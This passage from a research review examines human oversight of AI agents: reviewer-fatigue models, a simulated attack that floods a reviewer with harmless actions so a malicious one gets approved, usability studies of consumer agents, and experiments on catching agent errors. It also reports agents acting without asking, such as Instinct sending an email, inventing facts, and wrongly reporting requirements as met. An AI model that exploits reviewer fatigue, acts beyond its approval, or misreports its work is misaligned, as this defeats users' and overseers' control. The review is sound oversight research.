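Mitchell and colleagues propose several tools to help with this problem, such as ones that explain actions more clearly or group related ones. They doubt that tools are enough, because explanations take attention that reviewers are already short of, can be wrong, and may increase trust unjustifiably. They add that no interface can fix exhaustion from long sessions or a reviewer's lack of expertise, so employers must also change how they organise the work.

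The experiment by Hossain and colleagues partly supports both sides. Volunteers with better interfaces gave far fewer unsafe approvals, but each made only 12 decisions, so the results can't show whether the benefit would last until the two-hundredth. Organisational measures also do little for household users, who have no employer to schedule their breaks or find a colleague to take over.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the necessary advances, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also argue that a flexible system serving people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes. They don't think user ratings of agents will correct the problem, because users often prefer fluent and agreeable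 answers that discourage scrutiny.

They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, so human feedback is becoming a less reliable way to correct them. This trend would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because careless human approvals would have less influence on training.

A more moderate form of the objection still holds after these replies. Suppose an agent makes 20 serious mistakes a year and its overseer catches 80% of them, so that 4 get through. If a better agent makes only 2 and its inattentive overseer catches 40%, an average of 1.2 get through, so the combination is safer even though the overseer is worse. But the remaining mistakes may be the unusual and damaging ones, which, as Bainbridge argued, automation leaves people least prepared to handle.

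### When more review makes a system less safe

If a reviewer's attention is limited, an agent has to use it selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) considers a guard, a program that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard sends the rest to a person. A lower threshold means more review. Turan assumes that each request uses up some of the person's attention, so the guard's policy affects how reliable its reviewer is. Most evaluations instead assume that the person is always reliable, under which more review can only help.

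The paper combines measurements with simulations. Turan compiled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, choosing many that were difficult or disguised, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. The guard scored the clear cases with fixed rules and the others with a language model. To catch every dangerous action, it had to send nearly all the safe ones for review. Turan set a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that should be blocked and 1 for a false alarm. Asking the person about almost everything then gave the lowest total penalty, though a less extreme ratio could change that result.

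Turan also measured disagreement about which actions are risky, using a language model to play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.52. Turan calls this a proxy for human judgement, but it partly reflects the different attitudes to risk the model was told to adopt, so it is weak evidence of how often people disagree. It is still plausible that reasonable people would differ over installing an unfamiliar software package, and a guard cannot match all their judgements.

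The fatigue is entirely simulated. After *ℓ* reviews, the simulated person catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

Here *C* is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do without mistakes. Each further review lowers the share of dangerous actions they catch by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan combined this formula with the guard's real scores and tried different thresholds.

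| Capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions that run at that threshold | Dangerous actions that run if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, safety is highest when the person reviews only some of the actions. With too little review, the guard lets dangerous actions run without asking the person, and with too much, the person tires and approves them. Turan states that this peak follows from the model's assumptions about fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The model also leaves out rest and assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than an ordinary user would meet, so the percentages can't be used to decide how many prompts a real product should show.

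Under the same assumptions, an attacker could get one malicious action approved by hiding it among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% kept the reviewer from tiring until the attacker had added about 100. Its protection then declined too, and was gone by about 250. In this comparison, the malicious action appears to always reach the reviewer. In practice, a guard that sends fewer actions for review is more likely to let a well-disguised malicious action run without review.

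Turan credits earlier researchers with the idea of a reviewer who tires and with the attack, and proposes a study to measure the fatigue curve in people. Until someone runs that study, the model can show how a safety peak could arise, but not where it is.

### A worked example

An invented example with simpler numbers shows which assumptions matter. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 2 of them harmful, and a guard sends the riskiest *k* to a person. On average, the riskiest 5 include 40% of the harmful actions, the riskiest 20 include 80%, and all 200 include 100%. The person catches a fraction 0.9 × e^(−*k*/100) of the harmful actions they see, which is 86% for 5 reviews, 74% for 20 and 12% for 200.

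Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all harmful actions that the person catches. With 20 reviews, that is 0.80 × 0.74, or 59%. The first row of the table shows this calculation for each number of reviews, and the other rows each change one assumption.

| Assumption | 5 reviews | 20 reviews | 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 34% | 59% | 12% |
| Attention starts fresh and declines with each review | 35% | 65% | 39% |
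| Fatigue sets in ten times more slowly | 36% | 71% | 74% |
| No fatigue | 36% | 72% | 90% |
| The guard ranks actions at random | 2% | 7% | 12% |

The fall from 59% to 12% comes from the assumed fatigue. Without fatigue, reviewing everything is best. The riskiest 20 actions include 80% of the harmful ones, so reviewing all 200 is better only if the person stays more than 80% as accurate as they would be with 20. The formula reduces their accuracy to 17% of that level.

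The formula is also pessimistic because it assumes that someone with 200 reviews ahead of them is inattentive from the start. The second row instead assumes that attention declines during the session and that harmful actions arrive at random points. Twenty reviews are still best, but reviewing everything is now better than reviewing only five. If the person could see the riskiest actions first, later reviews would not worsen the results under this assumption. But the person sees an agent's actions in the order it takes them, so the harmful one may come last.

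Selective review depends on how well the guard ranks actions. With a random ranking, 20 reviews catch only 7% of the harmful actions. A guard that judges actions one at a time may also give a low rank to a step in a harmful sequence, or to the cancellation of the wrong hotel booking. The person would then never see that action, even if they had attention left to review it.

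## Usability tests of consumer agents

Models of reviewer fatigue assume that people understand each request and know how to respond to it. Usability tests check that assumption against how people use real products. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reports a Carnegie Mellon University study of people using two commercial agents for the first time. The researchers released a first version of the paper in September 2025 and presented the final version at a conference in May 2026. They studied usability rather than oversight, but many of the problems they saw would also make an agent hard to supervise.

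### What companies sell as agents

Shome and colleagues first reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold to the general public as agents. They sorted the advertised uses into three categories: orchestration (operating other software for the user), creation (producing things such as slides or websites) and insight (research, analysis and recommendations). The study's project page, *Why Johnny can't use agents* (2026), lists 31 products under orchestration, 33 under creation and 87 under insight, with many in more than one category.

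The review recorded companies' claims rather than their products' actual capabilities. It also shows how loosely companies use the word "agent". For example, the insight category includes Spotify's AI DJ, which chooses music. People who have used only products like that have learned little about supervising an agent that can send email.

### A test with 31 first-time users

Each participant joined a one-hour video call and spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks. They used Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time, or Manus, a general-purpose agent that searches the web and controls a computer. Both products showed the agent's computer and had a "Take Over" button. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer sometimes asked what they believed was happening and what they expected next.

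The researchers wrote one task for each category. Participants planned a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They generally completed both of their tasks with reasonable success, but the paper's main text doesn't include a completion rate. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and doable, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents succeed at ordinary work. Even so, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot.

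After each task, participants rated the agent on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Slide making | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each score is the average of only 9 to 13 ratings. Only the difference in slide making would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

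Participants gave mostly good scores, although nearly half of them ran into an error. They rated the agents generously even when tasks failed, which Shome and colleagues think may partly reflect the novelty of agents. The ratings did reflect some of the problems, since Operator scored lowest on slide making, where websites often blocked it. But a high rating doesn't show that the user could follow what the agent was doing.

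### Five barriers

The researchers grouped the participants' difficulties into five barriers. The first is that agents did not behave as people expected. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides. Some thought it wanted them to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". The takeover button also lets a user step in to prevent a mistake, but someone who misunderstands it may not think to use it.

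Other participants gave the agent only the first step of the task, intending to continue from there. This is a sensible way to keep control, but the agents treated the first step as the whole task. Another participant wondered whether hiding the log of the agent's steps would make the agent faster. A user who believed that might well hide the log to save time.

The second barrier is that agents acted as though users already trusted them, without having given users reason to. One participant planning a holiday complained that the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or which view they preferred. As in the hotel task, when an agent guesses instead of asking, the user has to spot the guess in the result. Participants who distrusted the agents sometimes withheld access altogether. One, for example, would not share a Google account. Another wanted to plan the trip by hand and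 then compare that plan with the agent's. This is good supervision because it guards against anchoring on the agent's plan, but it takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

People also differed in how closely they wanted to work with an agent, but the agents mostly worked as if users wanted little involvement. One agent made slides of bat photographs with hardly any text for a participant who knew little about bats. Another participant wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails". Manus accepted new messages while it worked, but some people didn't notice the invitation to send them, and others feared that a message would derail it. That fear may keep an overseer from intervening when they see a mistake.

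This third barrier also made corrections difficult. One participant felt that the agent took longer to remove a block of text from a slide than to create the other seven slides. Several people preferred to start again, which is easy with slides but would not restore a cancelled hotel booking.

The fourth barrier is the effort of communicating with an agent. One participant described "an overwhelming amount of information". Some people wanted only the final result and others wanted regular updates, but both groups found the logs hard to read because important steps looked the same as routine ones. Both agents therefore provided a record but little of what Passi and Singh call observation, and a user who gives up on the log can check only the result.

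Users also struggled to tell the agent what they wanted. Many preferred to choose their own flights because the choice depended on air miles, stops and departure times together. One participant said that the AI "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". *AM-Bench* showed that agents rarely guess unstated limits correctly.

Finally, the agents often failed to detect when they could not do a task. Operator sometimes froze on slide-making websites, or kept repeating steps that had failed, without showing an error message. Many participants did not realise that anything was wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One regretted not stepping in, because they thought they could have solved the problem. Users have to detect such failures themselves, and these participants had never used an agent before.

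Manus also invented courses despite searching the web. The participant noticed, but the study did not measure how many such errors others missed. Some agents built slides with programming tools, which surprised people who had expected ordinary presentation software. Users who can't read code can't check how the agent made those slides, though they can judge how they look.

### What the test can and cannot show

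Thinking aloud reveals misunderstandings that other records would miss. A usage log might show that someone stopped when Operator asked them to take over, but not that they thought they had to make the slides themselves. The group was also large for this kind of research. Shome and colleagues cite studies in which interviewers had usually heard all the main themes after 12 to 24 interviews.

The method is much weaker for measuring how common the barriers are. The researchers agreed on the five barriers through discussion and mostly do not report how many participants encountered each one. They had no comparison group using a chatbot, so they cannot tell how much of the difficulty comes from tools. They acknowledge this but argue that familiar problems become more serious when an agent acts on an ambiguous instruction instead of answering it.

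The test was also too short to measure approval fatigue or to show how people supervise an agent after months of use. Participants were new to agents and might have improved with practice, but the interviewer's questions kept them thinking about what the agent was doing, and users at home don't get that prompting. The tasks produced plans and slides that people could inspect before using them, so mistakes did little harm. The test included no planted errors, so it could not measure how often participants missed the agent's mistakes.

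Companies have also replaced some of the software. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page. Shome and colleagues expect some difficulties to fade as models improve and users gain experience, but argue that people will still need to delegate, intervene and recover from errors. Their argument is convincing for unstated preferences, since even a more capable model can't reliably infer that a friend needs a bed. It is less convincing for Operator's silent failures, which a clear error message might have largely fixed.

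They recommend that agents let users edit a plan before work starts, pause the work and return to an earlier state. They also recommend that agents distinguish between complete, blocked and uncertain tasks. To test whether products do this, they propose measuring how often users must intervene, how long recovery takes, and how often an agent stalls without detecting it.

### Controls in Muse, Dots and Instinct

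Newer personal agents offer some of these controls. The evidence comes from company documents, which describe how a product should behave, and hands-on reviews, which report what happened to one person, usually someone experienced with technology who was looking for problems. Both are weaker evidence than a study with many users.

Besides Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, the comparison includes Instinct, an invite-only agent that people use through iMessage or WhatsApp.

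| Control | Muse | Dots | Instinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view of the agent's browser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taking over the browser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confirmation before purchases | Yes | Yes, with OpenAI's Wallet | Unclear |
| Standing permissions | Can be limited to a task, service, transaction or period | Built-in approval rules and the user's own | Unclear |
| Disconnecting accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes, but this does not automatically delete collected data |

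Nicole Nguyen tested all three for *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, a review in Hindustan Times. Instinct has no live view, which made Nguyen nervous. The lack of a live view also affects how people share passwords. In Creator Economy's *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes*, the writer asked Instinct to cancel a subscription, and it requested a two-factor code and then a Google password. It cancelled the subscription, but the writer could not see how it used either one. By contrast, Muse's email connection filters out one-time codes and password-reset links, according to TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*.

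Being able to take over from an agent does not always make the work smooth. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had to take over several times, not to correct mistakes but to solve CAPTCHAs, which websites use to block bots. The reviewer also found signing in too frustrating. A live view helps only while someone is watching. Exame's week-long test, *Uma semana com os dots* (2026), found that background tasks worked well, but that a user who needed an answer immediately ended up staring at the screen.

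Two reviewers kept the last step for themselves. Nguyen told Dots to prepare several subscription cancellations but leave the final click to the user. Dots opened the correct pages and sent a notification when they were ready. In Exame's test, the agent sorted the reporter's email and the reporter pressed the button to delete it. Keeping the last step for the user would suit the hotel task, because the traveller could read the reservation on the booking site before cancelling it. They would still have to notice the number of beds, but wouldn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

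Products can also require confirmation without special instructions. Muse requests approval through its interface, as TechRadar notes, so the agent does not have to interpret a "yes" in conversation. This reduces the risk that it treats the answer to one question as permission for something else. OpenAI's Wallet also requires approval to complete a purchase, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. Instinct's approval rules are harder to determine. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, an investor reported that Instinct had sent an email without asking, and the company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

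Other products show how confirmation could be more informative. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will share, where it will send it and why. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, Copilot's requests depend on the website as well as the action, and it may ask the user to watch or take control on banking and email sites. Neither company's list of example actions that need attention includes cancelling a reservation.

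Meta executives told Axios that they were mindful of approval fatigue, so Muse lets lower-risk actions proceed if the user has already authorised them (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Its Sentinel checks whether an existing policy covers each outgoing action, according to SiliconANGLE. A time limit can prevent an approval from applying months later, but even a recent approval can cover actions the user didn't foresee. One user who had allowed follow-up messages found that Muse had sent mistaken ones to buyers.

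*Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Dots combine built-in approval rules with rules that users write themselves. When Dots look for ways to help without being asked, they can read data but cannot send messages or change files. This limit protects even users who never open the settings, whereas custom rules help only those who know what to prohibit.

Disconnecting an account from an agent can leave data behind. Nguyen advises people who stop using an agent to wipe its memory as well as disconnect their accounts. Creator Economy quotes Instinct's privacy policy, under which disconnecting a service does not automatically delete the data collected from it. Users can delete that data on an Instinct web page. The AI Incident Database describes a user who disconnected Google and received a summary of stored emails from Instinct three hours later. The report does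 not establish that Instinct still had access to the Gmail account. Meta lets users disconnect services from Muse and tell it to forget specific things.

ChatGPT also separates permissions from connections. According to OpenAI, its app permissions control how ChatGPT uses a connected account but do not change the access that the outside service has granted. A traveller who wants to end an agent's access to their mail therefore has to disconnect the account, not just restrict the agent's permissions.

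## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's errors

Unlike the usability test by Shome and colleagues, experiments can count the mistakes that people miss, because the researchers know which of the agent's answers or actions are wrong. Several of the most detailed use Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and edits files. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of it with 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users of a consumer product.

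### Small errors in a long trace

Magentic-UI lets users supervise an agent by editing its plan, taking over its browser, approving irreversible actions, and reading a trace of steps, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They had the agent add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order and collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe website. They also asked it how much a family of two adults and two small children would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

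Participants working with the agent got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium pass task in 10 of 12. In the most common aquarium error, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants affected noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

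Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many concentrated on the final answer and looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. A total based on an estimated ticket price looked plausible, so they had no reason to check it. Some had doubts but did not act on them. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart while the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

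Running three tasks at once made checking harder, but it resembles how participants hoped to use such an agent, since eight of the 12 wanted to do something else while it worked.

The correct answer was also not always clear. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. One of the three also noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes, but thought five was enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect people to keep reviewing agents' work even as models improve, partly because users change their minds about what they want once they see results.

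### A reasonable process can hide a wrong answer

A summary might help when a full trace is too long to read. In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged the agent's finished answers. They saw one of three summaries beside the full trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, for instance that the family did not want guest passes.

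| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The detection rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary also came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were.

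Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable, and one thought they might have followed a similar process themselves. A flowchart can show that the agent opened a price list and compared the options, but not that it read the wrong line.

The specification left out the process, which caused a different problem. People using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary, and one complained that the context was "very torn apart". Many praised the list of assumptions because it showed them choices they might have made differently. But one participant observed that when the agent selects the evidence, reviewers tend to follow its approach, so they can check the sources it used but not a better one it never opened.

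### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that links the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement opens the relevant step and screenshot, and a symbol shows whether the requirement is met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. The agent ran on GPT-5, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web themselves and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

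The paper reports its results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. In its usual form,

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. For example, when participants missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.82 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary trace. The difference of 1.18 points divided by a standard deviation of about 1.34 is 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value here means that the new interface had the lower average.

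| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The gain in speed is mostly for errors that participants caught, and its interval includes zero, so the interface may not have saved any time. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't help them find more errors, which was its main purpose. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because they rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the ordinary trace.

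The increase in misplaced confidence is the largest effect, but it is uncertain. The interval barely excludes zero, and the calculation appears to treat 22 missed errors as independent even though they came from at most 12 people. The green tick beside each requirement that the agent had supposedly met may have contributed to the increase. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A real product that relied on the agent to summarise its own work might make the same mistake.

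Programmers who check an agent's code can be just as overconfident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

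In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests. In 23 cases this was a generic check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants overlooked the evidence in five of those 35 cases, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and fixed it in the other 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

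One task shows why the choice of test matters. The agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero, while testing a cancelled charge does not. A person has to think about refunds to choose the first test, and more experienced programmers seem to have been better at this. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

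Feedback may help people catch errors. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but were better at recognising a defect when the evidence was in front of them. This modestly supports a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues to train users in what kinds of errors to expect. But every participant got the feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice, and one participant said they had begun to suspect a trap. Participants' confidence did not become a better guide to whether they had missed something.

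Another possible remedy is to add cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think about a problem before or while they see an AI's suggestion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest trying them to reduce overconfidence, but did not include any in their own interface.

### Editing the plan and supervising each step

Participants in these studies mostly reviewed work that the agent had finished. Involving people earlier might let them prevent errors and teach them when to trust the agent. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested both ideas in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people recruited online. They assigned participants to four groups: one left everything to the agent, one could edit its plan, one supervised each step, and one did both. Those supervising the steps could approve an action, give feedback or specify a different action.

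He et al. studied an agent that used GPT-3.5 to carry out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Three of its plans were flawed. The study measured calibrated trust, which means trusting a good plan and distrusting a flawed one. Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in all four groups, so involving users did not improve it. For the flawed plans it ranged from 3% to 27%, so most people trusted them. The plans were orderly and covered most of the task, and one participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

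This measure is rather strict, because any imperfection made a plan count as flawed. The agent's plan for the credit card task was imperfect, for example, but led to the correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so someone who trusted it was arguably right. By contrast, the plan for the Japan trip task got the highest rating, but the agent succeeded only 6% of the time without supervision. It usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, an error that no review of the plan could have revealed.

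Performance results were mixed. The table shows how often tasks ended correctly, overall and in the three tasks where involvement made the clearest difference.

| Task | Fully automatic | Edit the plan | Supervise the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
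| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan, wrong choice later) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. People helped when the agent had made an error they could correct at that stage, but their edits made things worse when the plan was already right. Everyone who supervised the agent on the trip to Japan could have rejected the wrong itinerary, but more than three quarters still ended up with a wrong result. Being involved also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence, though lower confidence may have been appropriate, since the agent failed about half the time.

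Some of these difficulties were specific to the software. It could carry out only one action for each main step of a plan, and the currency plan failed because it put two transactions in the same step. Participants had to apply this rule to spot the problem, though a tutorial explained it and they could look it up while editing. They could not return to the plan once the agent had started. A newer agent would probably handle both transactions without help, so the success rates are out of date. The lack of improvement in trust is harder to dismiss, because this experiment was much larger than the Magentic-UI studies.

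### Approval prompts and rules set in advance

Household users see an agent's mistakes more often in approval prompts than in a plan editor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of handling permissions with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

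One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automatic reviewer that allowed eight actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. A third group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Result | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
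|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, than that of people who had to approve or reject each action. Their rules seldom allowed or blocked an action automatically, because they set 114 of the 140 to "ask". When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. All three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

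The experiment doesn't show why people approved more actions after writing rules. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already been careful. The groups also saw different sets of actions, because a "never" rule blocked some of the most objectionable ones before they could appear in a prompt.

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not lead people to refuse more of the unrequested actions either. Turan's model of a tired reviewer predicts a benefit from fewer prompts, but this experiment is a weak test of that model. The people who approved everything took only about eight seconds per action and finished in less than three minutes, so fatigue probably had little time to develop.

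Some approvals were reasonable. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't ask for but a traveller might well welcome. Participants also risked none of their own money or messages. Yan later added some people to the rule-writing group without random assignment. The result was similar in the original randomised sample, but that sample had only 16 people in the rule-writing group.

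Yan suggests previewing how many prompts an "ask" rule will produce and offering narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give users time to cancel. These suggestions are reasonable given the results, but the experiment did not test them.

### Watching an agent narrows attention

A person can watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of answering prompts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. A common example is a pre-ticked consent box. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

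Participants avoided 10 of the 16 manipulative designs more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They avoided four equally often, which the paper counts as improvements, and two less often. The share who avoided the ticked consent box rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when supervising, while the share who avoided creating an unnecessary account fell from 40% to 25%. Each figure comes from roughly a dozen people at most. Some of the improvement came from participants skipping tasks when the agent did something unexpected. Skipping a task can protect users even if they haven't identified the problem, but it leaves the task undone.

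When supervising the agent, people also tended to look at whatever it selected and ignore the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." People reported no manipulative design in 59% of their answers when they worked alone and in 66% when they watched the agent. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, often missing something as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took their attention away from the website.

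It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the overseer. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Human overseers did worst on those same five. Operator seems to have been good at recognising when a decision belonged to the user, but users often decided poorly.

### What rarer errors would do to detection

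Errors were common in all these experiments. Half the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, as were 7 of 18 actions in Yan's simulated day. As in the test by Hossain and colleagues, this gave participants reason to stay alert, but they still missed many errors. However, they had nothing at stake, so they may have been less alert than people using an agent for real tasks. One of the programmers said they would have checked more carefully if the tasks had felt important.

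The closest evidence on rarer errors comes from the order of the programming tasks. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single success might be enough to make people relax. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because those 11 cases came from only six people, and because participants were no more likely overall to fix a hidden defect after a visible failure than before one.

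People also have a reason to check less when errors are rare. With the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, participants caught 54% of wrong answers, rejected 8% of correct ones and took 233 seconds per answer. Someone who kept up that performance over 1,000 answers would spend about 65 hours reviewing them, however few were wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Checking time per error caught |
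|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 271 | 42 | 14 minutes |
| 1% | 5 | 83 | 12 hours |

At 1%, nearly all the reviewer's suspicions are mistaken, and few people would spend 12 hours to find one wrong ticket price. They would probably start to check less, which would be sensible for low-stakes tasks, but the habit might carry over to the occasional bank transfer or deleted file.

Newer models are likely to make fewer of the mistakes in these experiments, such as choosing an itinerary that contradicts the request. A larger share of the remaining errors will probably depend on something the user never mentioned, like whether the family lives in Washington State. Reviewers will find those errors hard to notice because the agent's steps are sound and its answer would be right for a user in different circumstances.

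Measuring how well people catch rare errors would require a different kind of experiment, in which people use an agent for weeks and only occasionally encounter a planted mistake. It would also need many more judgements than the last Magentic-UI study, which collected 96. If 1% of the answers in that study had been wrong, it would have contained about one error.

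## Interviews and surveys of developers who supervise coding agents

Short experiments can't show how people fit supervision into a working week. Software developers have been doing this the longest. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with developers about how they oversee coding agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) draws on observations of developers at work, followed by an analysis of Reddit discussions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveys developers about reviewing code and approving actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews and a survey to study permission requests.

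| Study | Participants | Dates | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 interviewees, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked | July–August 2025 | Professional contacts, who suggested others |
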